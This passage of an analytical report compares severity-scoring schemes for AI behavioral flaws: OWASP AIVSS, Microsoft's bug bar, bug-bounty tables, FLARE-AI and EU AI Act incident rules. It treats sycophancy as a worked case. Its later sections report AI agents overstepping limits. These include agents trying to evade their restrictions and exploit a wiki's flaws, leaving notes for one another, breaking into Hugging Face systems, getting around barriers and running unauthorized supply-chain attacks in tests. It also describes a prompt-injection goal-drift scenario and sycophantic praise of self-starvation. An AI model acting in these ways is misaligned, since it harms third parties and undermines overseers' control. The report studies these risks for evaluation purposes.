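| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Supply chain and dependency risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
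| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The CVSS scores cover all four bands, from Low to Critical, but after the uplift seven examples are Critical and three are High. OWASP tells users to go by the band and not the decimal because AIVSS scores are ordinal, so a step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not represent as much extra harm as a step from 9.0 to 10.0. For the same reason, it tells them not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. A security team with these ten findings would therefore have seven tied for top priority.

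OWASP also expects the uplift to change the order of findings significantly, and recommends using the AIVSS order rather than the CVSS order to decide what to fix. In its own ten examples, however, only cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places, and their scores were 0.3 apart before the uplift. A larger change would require findings from agents that differ more than these do, since all ten have factor sums of at least 6.5.

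In December 2025 OWASP also asked its expert contributors to rank the ten risks. They placed goal and instruction manipulation among the three most severe, although its example has the lowest score in the table. They ranked cascading failures low, although the example for that risk is rated Critical. The comparison is imperfect because the contributors ranked whole categories, while the table scores one scenario from each, and the scenario for goal and instruction manipulation is mild. Still, the survey gives the formula little support. OWASP cites the narrow spread of the rankings as a reason for a weighted score with several factors, but the formula gives all ten factors the same weight.

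### The example nearest to a disposition

Goal and instruction manipulation is the closest of the ten to a behavioral flaw. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant. The assistant then gives inaccurate results without triggering an alert from behavioral monitoring. As with sycophancy, the harm is that people unknowingly get worse answers, rather than a data theft or an outage.

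The CVSS base score is only 2.1 because the attack is difficult and the losses of confidentiality and integrity are both Low. OWASP gives the assistant 1 each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and 0.5 for autonomy. The other three factors are 0, so the sum is 6.5.

Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.0 = 7.1

The rating rises from Low to High. OWASP interprets such a large uplift to mean that the risk comes mainly from how the organization has deployed the agent, not from the technical flaw. It advises restricting the agent, for instance by reducing its autonomy or shortening its memory, and warns that fixing the flaw alone will barely lower the score.

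The scenario still depends on an attacker. The base score measures how hard the manipulation is to carry out, and OWASP justifies the persistence rating by noting that memory lets the attacker condition the assistant over several sessions. If the same assistant had become inaccurate because its developer trained it badly, users would get the same wrong answers, but an analyst would have no attack complexity or exploit maturity to rate.

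In the weighted average, the inaccurate results and everything else that CVSS measures about the attack account for only about 0.8 of the assistant's 7.1 points. If the base score had been 0, the assistant would still have scored 6.3.

Several of the ratings seem inconsistent with OWASP's rubric. OWASP rates this assistant 1 for language, which requires that ordinary language directly drive tools and planning, but rates it 0 for tools. OWASP also rates it 1 for self-modification because its goal drifts during the conversation, but the rubric requires an agent that can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code. A stricter analyst might choose 0.5 for language, context and self-modification, which would lower the factor sum to 5.0 and the score to 5.9, or Medium.

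OWASP also makes a mistake in the base score by counting the attacker's own part in the dialogue as user interaction, as Llama did in the study by Mansour Bahar and Wazan. Correcting this would probably raise the score. Since even the designers' worked example leaves the severity band open to argument, two companies using AIVSS independently could easily disagree about similar products.

### Scoring a sycophantic companion chatbot

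OWASP gives no example of sycophancy, so the product, ratings and arithmetic that follow are this report's own illustration. The product is a hypothetical companion chatbot that people talk to daily as they would to a friend. It remembers earlier conversations and tends to agree with whatever its users say about themselves and others. It can only talk, so it cannot take actions such as sending email or spending money.

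Under the strictest reading of CVSS, the flattery causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the base score is 0. The factors might be as follows:

- Language gets 0.5, because the app uses ordinary language for conversation and not to operate tools.
- Context gets 0.5, since the app responds to a few narrow signals such as the user's mood.
- Non-determinism, opacity and persistence each get 1. The replies vary with weak guardrails, nobody can trace why the app gave a particular reply, and its memory lasts across sessions.
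- The other five factors get 0.

The factor sum is 4.0. With the default threat multiplier and no mitigation, the score is (10 − 0) × 0.4 × 0.97 = 3.88, which rounds to 3.9, or Low.

The threat multiplier is hard to choose because nobody exploits sycophancy. One analyst might count users' daily encounters with the behavior as active exploitation in the wild, which gives a score of 4.0 (Medium). Another might reason that no exploit exists and choose the value for theoretical flaws, which gives 2.0. The choice of mitigation value widens the range of possible scores further.

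| Threat multiplier | No or weak mitigation | Partial mitigation | Strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively exploited (1.00) | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Working exploit exists (0.97) | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Theoretical only (0.50) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

OWASP wants users to treat the difference between 3.9 and 4.0 as meaningful, because the two scores fall in different bands, and to ignore the larger difference between 2.0 and 3.9. But this chatbot's band depends on how the analyst interprets the word "exploited", not on any fact about the app or its users.

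The score also depends on how generously the analyst rates the factors. The assistant in OWASP's goal-manipulation example resembles this companion because both work through conversation and long-term memory and have no relevant tools. An analyst who copied that example's ratings would use a factor sum of 6.5 and get a score of 6.3 instead of 3.9.

### Whether AIVSS permits a base score of 0

OWASP's reporting format accepts any CVSS base score from 0.0 to 10.0, so software that follows the format would process this calculation without an error. But the format also requires the analyst to assign each finding to one of ten risk categories, and sycophancy doesn't properly fit any of them. The closest is goal and instruction manipulation, but OWASP describes that as the risk that someone subverts the agent's decision-making toward malicious ends. OWASP does use the term "behavioral misalignment"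 elsewhere, but attributes it to corrupted instructions, poisoned memory or unsafe interaction with other systems, none of which caused the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

The companion app also falls outside OWASP's working definition of an agent, which requires a system that plans and acts through external tools. In version 0.5, OWASP stated that agents differ fundamentally from chatbots. A company could still enter numbers for its companion app in the form, but it would be using AIVSS for something it was not designed to do.

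OWASP's explanation of the uplift gives another reason to distrust a score with a base of 0. OWASP describes an agent's capabilities as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, but its formula adds the uplift to the base score. Multiplication would keep a base of 0 at 0, however powerful the agent was. The added uplift is largest when the base is 0, because the whole scale is then left to fill. The companion's 3.9 points therefore do not amplify any flaw.

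### An honest model gets the same score

With a base score of 0, the formula reduces to the factor sum multiplied by the threat and mitigation values. None of the ten factors measures whether the model flatters people. If the company replaced the sycophantic model with one that politely tells users when they are wrong, the app would still have long-term memory, variable replies and no tools, so the factor sum would stay at 4.0 and the score at 3.9.

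Analysts score a product only when there is a flaw to report, so if the new model is honest, it would not be scored. The analyst therefore makes the important judgment, whether there is a flaw at all, before using the calculator. Among flaws with a base score of 0, AIVSS does not distinguish serious ones from trivial ones. An AI companion that encourages a user to stop eating would get 3.9, the same score as one that uses too many exclamation marks.

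The non-determinism factor measures how much the output varies for the same input, not how often a behavior occurs, although OWASP argues that the variable behavior of agents calls for assessing probability instead of exploitability. As a result, a disposition can score lower when it appears more consistently. A companion that always flattered its users, in a fully predictable way, would get 0 for non-determinism and 2.9 overall, while one that flattered them half the time would get 1 and keep its score of 3.9.

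The score would also mislead a company about remedies. Limiting the companion's memory to a single session would lower persistence to 0.5 and the score to 3.4, and erasing the memory after every message would lower the score to 2.9. Either change might help somewhat, since memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. Retraining the model would change none of the factors. At best, the company could claim the retraining as a mitigation, which would lower the score from 3.9 to 2.6. Going back to an earlier model, as OpenAI did, would be similarly hard to see in the score.

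If the analyst argued that the flaw caused some loss of integrity, the base score would rise above 0 and the flaw would add to the companion's AIVSS score. With a base score of 2.1, as in the goal-manipulation example, the companion would get 5.2. But that argument would reopen the disagreement over what integrity means for a chatbot, and each point of base score adds only 0.6 points to the AIVSS score.

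### Flaws in agents that act

AIVSS is more useful for AI agents, the systems it was made for. An agent that tends to act beyond what the user authorized can damage files and services. CVSS can measure that damage, which depends heavily on how freely the agent can act. OWASP describes an agent that interprets a request to clear a cache as an instruction to delete the whole file system. It also describes a trading agent that misreads a prompt, begins making unauthorized high-risk trades and ignores the command to stop. The trading case involves no attacker, and the deletion can happen without one.

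Suppose a coding agent tends to delete files it shouldn't, and an analyst gives the flaw a base score of 7.0. One company runs the agent in a test environment with restricted tools and full logs, which gives a factor sum of 2. Another lets it work alone on live servers with broad access, which gives a factor sum of 8. The first deployment scores 7.6 (High) and the second 9.3 (Critical). This ranking is sensible, and the base score alone would not have produced it. OWASP's advice to restrict the agent also makes sense, because a company can cut off the agent's access to live servers in an afternoon but may have to wait months for a better model.

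One of the ten scored examples, the untraceability scenario, does not start with an attacker. A development error leaves gaps in the logs of several agents running in parallel, so investigators cannot reconstruct what happened during an incident. The base score is 5.3 and the AIVSS score is 8.3. OWASP is therefore willing to score a defect that the developer caused by accident, but the damage is still to the integrity of records, a type of harm that CVSS already covers.

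Even for agents, the score doesn't account for how often the behavior occurs or how many people use the agent. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files in one task out of ten gets the same score as one that does so in one task out of a million, if the analyst gives both flaws the same base score. OWASP calls the results measures of both risk and severity, but a measure of risk would need to include both the rate of the behavior and the number of users.

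The factors are a reasonable start on describing an agent's setting. Autonomy and tools indicate what it can do without a person stepping in, and persistence indicates whether one conversation can influence the next. A company could skip the total and use the ratings as a checklist of where a disposition might do damage. OWASP partly supports this use by listing the factors that matter most for each category of risk, such as language, autonomy, non-determinism and context for goal and instruction manipulation. The formula doesn't use these lists, so a point for identity raises the score as much as a point for language.

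### The earlier proposal and its ethical metrics

The first proposal for AIVSS was much closer to scoring the effects of a model's behavior on people. Huang, in *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS*, published it with a simple calculator around December 2024. The second version of the calculator combined three parts:

```
Base        = AV × AC × PR × UI × Scope
AI-specific = Robustness × Data sensitivity × Ethical impact
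              × Decision criticality × Adaptability
Impact      = (Confidentiality + Integrity + Availability + Safety) ÷ 4

Score       = 0.25 × Base + 0.45 × AI-specific + 0.30 × Impact
```

The base part used the ease-of-attack weights from CVSS 3.1 and multiplied them by 1.5 if the scope was Changed. Each AI-specific metric ran from 0.2 (Very Low) to 1 (Very High), and each kind of impact from 0 to 1. In the accompanying checklist, the ethical metric covered bias, transparency, accountability and potential impact on society. Decision criticality covered safety, financial loss, damage to reputation and disruption of operations.

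This calculator could give a sycophantic companion a higher score than an honest one. Suppose both are on the network and easy to reach, with user interaction Required and Medium ratings for the four AI-specific metrics other than ethical impact. The sycophantic companion scores 0.21 if it is rated Very High for ethical impact and High for safety impact, while the honest one scores 0.10 with ratings of Very Low and None. These ratings are again invented for illustration.

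However, it combined the metrics poorly. It multiplied the five AI-specific metrics together, so a low rating on any one of them shrank the effect of the others. In the companion example, raising ethical impact from the lowest rating to the highest adds only about 0.05 to the score. For an app that harmed its users but held little sensitive data, the low data rating would cancel most of the points for harm.

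The direction of some metrics is also unclear. The calculator gives the highest value to Very High robustness, so on a literal reading a model that resists attacks well gets a worse score than one that doesn't. Adaptability has the same problem, since the checklist defines it through good practices such as continuous monitoring and the ability to retrain the model. Perhaps Huang meant the labels to describe the level of risk rather than the property itself. The scale is also confusing, because the calculator caps the base part at 10 even though that part can never exceed 0.71 and the highest possible total is 0.93.

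By version 0.5, OWASP had replaced the AI-specific metrics with the ten factors for agents. Version 0.8 has no separate input for ethical, societal or safety impact, although its text still mentions "Impact Metrics" when describing what business owners should contribute to an assessment. Replacing the metrics removed the inputs most useful for scoring behavioral flaws, but it probably made scoring more consistent, because people can check whether an agent has long-term memory more easily than they can agree on its ethical impact.

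Version 0.8 of AIVSS leaves effects on people and on the organization to the judgment of a governance board. OWASP recommends that companies set up this board to decide which uses of agents to allow, and that it include a senior leader who can assess those effects. The board sees the AIVSS score but has to look elsewhere for evidence about users.

OWASP is working with partners on decision trees to accompany the scores, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) hosts an unfinished set of them. The table in CERT/CC's *AIVSS Predictability and Influence* is meant to cover how well people can anticipate a system's behavior and whether the system could deceive or mislead its users. An analyst rates the system's non-determinism, opacity, verifiability and "deceptiveness potential", and the table then classifies the system as Verifiable, Uncertain or Opaque.

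Deceptiveness potential has three levels, Plain, Fluent and Persuasive, and the highest covers deepfakes, persona imitation and social manipulation. The levels describe what a system can do, not how often it misleads anyone, so a companion with a convincing personality could be rated Persuasive even if it never told a lie. The current definition also refers to deceptive "AI-generated vulnerability reports", which is much narrower than the table's stated purpose. The rating would make no difference for the companion, because CERT/CC classifies every system with high variation and an opaque internal process as Opaque, whatever its potential to deceive.

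## Severity scales based on outcomes

Some severity scales start from the harm rather than the attack. A reviewer picks a level based on what happened, or could happen, to people, property or services. Psychological harm can then count even if nobody read, altered or blocked any data, so the GPT-4o update would not get the 0.0 it gets on the strictest reading of CVSS. But the reviewer has to name a harm and connect it to the model, which is difficult for a tendency that many people encounter but that visibly hurts only a few.

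### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft publishes a "bug bar", a list of the kinds of vulnerability it recognizes and how severe it considers each one. It extended the list to AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The current version rates security vulnerabilities as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, and treats harmful content separately.

Microsoft's severity rating for attacks that manipulate a model's answers, such as prompt injection, depends on what the attacker gains. An attack is Critical if it lets someone steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to Important. These ratings are the same whether the attacker hides an instruction in an email or alters an image to fool a classifier.

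For attacks that extract information, the rating depends on how sensitive the information is.

| What the attacker obtains | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working copy of the model | Critical | Important | Low |
| Records from the training data, or sensitive details about them | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data, or a sensitive property of the whole data set | Moderate | Low | Low |
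| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

Copying a secret model is therefore Critical and copying a public one is Low, even if the attacker does the same thing in both cases. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is, but the tables are based mostly on consequences.

For harmful content, Microsoft decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". It considers how deep the model's answer goes, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. Its eleven categories of harmful content include self-harm, hate speech, election integrity, unfair treatment and inappropriate language.

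If GPT-4o had been a Microsoft product, the reply praising hunger would have fit Microsoft's self-harm category, which covers content that encourages behavior likely to cause physical or psychological injury. Praise for a bad business plan is harder to classify. The closest category, information integrity, covers false or misleading content only if it was "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", and nobody at OpenAI intended the flattery. Microsoft could still have accepted a report of it, because the company describes its categories as incomplete and reserves the right to classify other problems as it sees fit.

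A chatbot that swears at customers and one that encourages them to starve themselves could both be in scope, so the team investigating them would need another way to rank their urgency.

Most of the categories also concern single pieces of content. The exception is fairness, which covers behavior that gives people worse service because of characteristics such as race or gender. A reporter can usually show this only by comparing many answers, so Microsoft already accepts reports about one kind of disposition. It could add sycophancy as a category too, though it would have no severity rating either.

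### A severity table for each company

Bug bounty programs need to grade harmful content because the grade usually determines the reward. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) describes how Intigriti, a bug bounty platform, does this. Intigriti still uses CVSS for security findings, such as a prompt injection that makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order. For harmful, misleading or biased output, it draws up a separate severity table with each client. Severity depends on the category of harm, the audience, the real-world exposure and the client's own worst case.

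Barlow gives the example of a model that produces hateful language, a flaw CVSS does not apply to. The same words would do far more damage in marketing for a children's book than on an internal company page. She argues that a bank and an entertainment app could likewise need different ratings for the same flaw.

Barlow does not set out a finished table, since every client would have its own. She does mention a common six-point scale that runs from None through Low, Medium, High and Critical to Exceptional. With invented ratings, two companies might use it for sycophancy like this:

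| What the chatbot does | Eating-disorder clinic | Joke-writing app |
|---|---|---|
| Praises a weak joke | None | Low |
| Calls a risky investment brilliant | Medium | Medium |
| Agrees that the user should skip meals | Exceptional | High |

Even this rough table separates dangerous sycophancy from the trivial kind, which AIVSS could not do for the companion app.

Barlow also wants rewards to depend on how severe, repeatable and exposed the harmful outcome is, rather than on how clever the jailbreak was. This suits sycophancy, which usually takes no cleverness to trigger, but the emphasis on repeatability fits less well because a tendency may appear in only a small share of conversations.

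A bigger problem is that the table mostly describes the company's worst case. Barlow lists financial exposure, regulatory exposure, brand damage and customer harm as the things to identify, and the first three are losses to the company. This hardly matters with hateful language, because what offends users also embarrasses the company. But a user who grows dependent on a sycophantic chatbot may use it more, and the company may lose nothing until somebody notices.

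The GPT-4o update shows how this could distort a rating. People in OpenAI's small trial seemed to like the new model, so a table based on brand damage would probably have rated its flattery Low before release. Once users and journalists were mocking the model, the same table would have rated the same flattery as more severe. A company can avoid this by rating harm to users in a separate row, without regard to cost, but Barlow's proposal doesn't require it to.

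Ratings from tables written for different clients also can't be compared. If a bank and a game studio both report a High, outsiders can't tell whether the flaws are similar, so the ratings would be of little use in a public catalog. Intigriti sells this service, and Barlow gives no figures on whether different reviewers using the same table reach the same rating.

### Individual and societal severity in FLARE-AI

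FLARE-AI, a flaw-reporting form that Longpre and colleagues designed, is meant to work for every company and asks the reporter to describe severity and prevalence in words. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form uses the first two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the reporter to specialist authorities instead.

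In the first days of the GPT-4o update, a reporter who knew of no harm and saw no way for an attacker to exploit the behavior would have filed a hazard report. After a user had fallen ill, the reporter would have filed an incident report for the same behavior. The reporter could then have chosen psychological harm from a list that also covers physical, economic, environmental and reputational harm. This is a clear improvement over CVSS and AIVSS, which have no field for psychological harm.

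An early version of the form had a single scale for the severity of harm. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed prototypes to 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the CERT Coordination Center. Researchers objected that sycophancy and subtle misinformation can look minor for one person but become severe at scale. Longpre and colleagues then replaced the single scale with two, one for harm to individuals and one for harm to society.

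With two scales, a reporter could have rated the April update low for a typical individual and high for society. A reader who saw only the first rating would have given the report low priority, and the second would have raised it. But the form also asks about prevalence. If the reporter rates societal severity high because the behavior reaches many people, and marks it as common for the same reason, a reader who combines the two answers counts the number of people affected twice. The two answers aren't always redundant, because some societal harms, such as a general loss of trust in medical advice, are more than the sum of individual ones. The reader needs to know which kind of societal harm the reporter had in mind.

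The consultation is good evidence that people who study AI flaws found one scale unsatisfactory, but weaker evidence that two scales work. Security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found, but their published feedback concerns matters such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the form improves triage, and acknowledge that most of the organizations they consulted were North American or European. Nobody has yet shown that two people reporting the same sycophantic model would choose the same word on each scale.

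The word for prevalence is even harder to interpret. When Longpre and colleagues compared existing forms, they took prevalence to mean how widespread or frequent an issue is, but those are two different quantities. The April update was widespread, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the model flattered users.

Their sample report has the same ambiguity. It describes an attack that recovers the final layer of a commercial language model through ordinary queries, and lists its severity as "high" and its prevalence as "uncommon". "Uncommon" could mean that few people attempt the attack or that few models are vulnerable to it. The sample also has only one severity field, despite the decision to use two. A reporter who has measured a rate can be more precise by entering it in the form's optional field for statistical evidence, for example as "12 of 400 test conversations".

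Longpre and colleagues also write that the severity of the impact can be used to fill in CVSS metrics, so that a report can go to the organizations that assign CVE numbers. They claim this only for traditional security vulnerabilities, which they say include prompt injection and model theft. Their form has fields for six of the eight base metrics in CVSS 3.1: attack vector, privileges, user interaction and the three kinds of damage that CVSS scores. Their list of fields does not mention attack complexity or scope.

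The severity word adds little, as their own sample shows. Suppose the attack works over the internet, succeeds repeatedly, needs no special access and involves no other user, and scope is Unchanged. If the analyst rates the loss of confidentiality High, the CVSS score is 7.5, or High. If the analyst rates it Low, because the attacker obtains one layer and not the whole model, the score is 5.3, or Medium. The reporter's "high" could settle the question only if the analyst chose the confidentiality rating to match it, and then the score would just repeat the reporter's opinion.

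An analyst also cannot work backward from the severity word to the metrics. An attack that copies secret data and an attack that takes a service offline can both score 7.5, although the first damages only confidentiality and the second only availability. The form's technical fields make the conversion possible.

The GPT-4o update could still get a CVSS score of 0.0, whatever the reporter had entered for society. Such a report fits better in AVID, a public database of AI failures that covers ethics and performance as well as security. Longpre and colleagues map the form's answers on severity, prevalence and reproducibility to AVID's scoring, which does not require damage to data or services.

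### Serious incidents in EU law

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold instead of a scale. If an event is a "serious incident", the company has to report it. According to the definition that DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes from the Act, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
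- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined and that companies have complained about the vagueness. An injury is reportable only if it is "serious," and it is far from clear which mental health injuries qualify.

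The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. In practice, these are the most advanced models on the market, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on a similar duty for high-risk AI systems, but it does not cover these models. Their providers can instead follow a code of practice, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes as voluntary but accepted by the Commission as a way to show compliance. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

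The code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods. As of August 2026, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* set these deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
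| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A provider has ten days to report a death but only two to report a disrupted power grid, so the deadlines do not rank incidents by severity. They probably reflect how soon the authorities may need to act, because a breach or an outage can still be spreading while the provider writes its report. The code also extends the Act's definition by adding cybersecurity breaches and stating that harm to health includes mental health.

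A provider needs only to "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victim or affected group, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement and the provider's response. The provider sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses.

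The code did not exist in April 2025, but OpenAI could have completed much of such a report about the GPT-4o update. It knew the dates, the model and its own response, and soon had an early account of the causes. It did not publicly identify anyone the update had harmed. Without a victim or an affected group, there is no serious incident and the deadlines do not start.

The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The reply in praise of hunger arguably qualifies, since the user was only pretending to be ill. A near miss doesn't require its own report and appears only as supporting data in a report on another incident. If a user who was really ill had received the same reply and stopped eating, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, or within 10 days if the user had died.

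Ordinary flattery falls below the threshold no matter how often it happens, because a provider must find that someone was seriously harmed. If flattery led a million people to each make a slightly worse decision, that would not clearly count as a serious incident.

The code does cover dispositions elsewhere, requiring providers to consider a model's "propensities", or behavioral tendencies, before release and throughout its use. Examples include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to manipulate or deceive, and collusion with other AI systems. Sycophancy is not named, but the code defines deception as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without requiring intent. A model that keeps telling people their bad plans are brilliant could meet this definition, though it would not meet Microsoft's test for misleading content.

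Under the code, providers should also consider the number of users and the possible effects on public mental health, but the code does not grade propensities. Each provider sets its own criteria for whether the resulting risk is acceptable, so it has as much discretion on this point as a company using Intigriti's tables.

A 2026 case tested the incident rules with a different behavioral flaw. Between May 11 and July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, to store results and leave tips for later agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. Four investigators attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, but would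 not say when.

It is unclear which row of the deadline table covers this case. If the agents did exploit the site's flaws, it may have been a serious cybersecurity breach. If they only left notes for one another, the behavior is troubling mainly because of what similar agents might do elsewhere, and the table has no row for that. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on standards for when and how to report such incidents, so the company apparently finds the existing rules incomplete. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also warns that future incidents may not be reportable under the Act, though he considers an earlier one, in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, to be reportable.

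### Harm without an identifiable victim

A study can sometimes show that a disposition has harmed people without identifying them. Suppose a company randomly gives ten million users its old model and another ten million a more flattering one. Over the next few months, 1,000 people in the first group and 1,200 in the second go to hospital with an eating disorder. A difference of this size would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the flattering model led to about 200 extra hospital stays.

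Nobody could identify which 200 of the 1,200 cases the new model caused. For a typical case in the second group, the chance that the new model made the difference is about one in six, so a reviewer who asked of each case whether the model was the probable cause could reject all 1,200. An outcome scale applied case by case would then record no harm, although comparing the two groups shows substantial harm.

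The EU code fits this case better than its wording about "a person" suggests, because the provider can name an affected group instead of a victim, and the code's standard is reasonable suspicion, which is lower than probable cause. A provider with these results would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect serious harm to anyone. But the code doesn't specify whether a statistical excess counts as an incident, so a provider that didn't want to report could insist on an identified patient.

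Companies also rarely have data on outcomes. A chatbot provider does not normally see its users' hospital records, and a small trial like OpenAI's measures whether people like a model, not whether they stay well. When OpenAI had to decide whether to release the April update, there were no outcomes to grade yet, and a study that followed users for months would have finished long after the company withdrew the update.

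## How often the behavior occurs

A company can't count harmed users before it releases a model, but it can test how often the model misbehaves. When a flaw is a tendency, such as sycophancy, that frequency is part of the flaw. Nobody decides when a sycophantic chatbot will flatter users, so the danger depends on how often it does. A security team, by contrast, learns most of what it needs from one successful exploit, because an attacker can use a working exploit at will. CVSS and AIVSS scores barely reflect how often a behavior occurs.

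A rate is the share of conversations, tasks or users in which a behavior appears. People often quote a rate without its denominator, or without mentioning that testers were trying to provoke the behavior, and either detail can change the rate a hundredfold.

### Responses, conversations, users and tasks

Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a week, and the chatbot replies ten times in each. It flatters them in 200 replies, which fall in 100 conversations with 50 different people.

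| Denominator | Affected | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| Conversations | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Users in that week | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |

All three rates are correct. The rate per response is useful for comparing two versions of a model, while the rate per user is closer to the number of people who may need help. A rate per user also needs a time period, since more people will have encountered the behavior after a year than after a week. For an agent, the task is usually the best unit. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one job, so a rate per step can make disastrous deletions look negligibly rare.

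OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses two of these denominators to estimate how often ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis or emotional reliance.

| Sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

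In the middle row, OpenAI counted users only if they showed explicit signs of planning or intent, but it also counted messages with implicit signs, so the two percentages measure slightly different things. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the groups together would overstate the total.

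These numbers measure the condition of ChatGPT's users, not a flaw in the model, since someone in a crisis may get an excellent reply. The rate of the flaw would be the share of such conversations in which ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI gave only the change in that rate, estimating that an update to GPT-5 had reduced poor responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. That could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation a week, the updated model would respond badly to 84,000 of them a week in the first case and 8,400 in the second.

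Rare behaviors are also hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 99 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 1,100 messages, and a company that counted the flags would report about 11 times the true rate. People can check the flagged messages, but they sometimes disagree. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

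### Provoked and ordinary rates

Testers looking for failures choose situations likely to cause them, so the rate they measure, the provoked rate, is usually far above the rate in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI built its mental health tests from conversations likely to draw bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic.

For the GPT-5 update, such tests showed the size of the improvement in only one of three areas.

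| Area | Failures in tests, before and after | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

Failures involving emotional reliance became about five times rarer in actual use, but a company with only the test results would have expected them to become 17 times rarer.

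OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of settings and compares Astra, the company's flagship model, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the model meets a barrier, such as an access warning, and OpenAI records whether it looks for a way around. Another test sets extremely hard hacking exercises and plants an easier target in the surrounding equipment. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. OpenAI also tested the models in office software, giving them ambiguous instructions and many chances to do something unauthorized.

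To estimate how often misbehavior occurs in more ordinary use, OpenAI simulated using Astra on internal coding tasks and labeled any misbehavior by severity. The security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that there were 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and Sol received 73.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on September 28, 2026 that Astra had behaved worse than earlier models in AISI's own simulation. AISI gave the models a cybersecurity test and counted the runs in which a model carried out a complete attack on software outside the assignment. The rates come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

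| Setting | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks the planted prize | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unauthorized outcome in office software | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Receives a serious flag in a simulated coding task | OpenAI | 0.13% | 0.06% |
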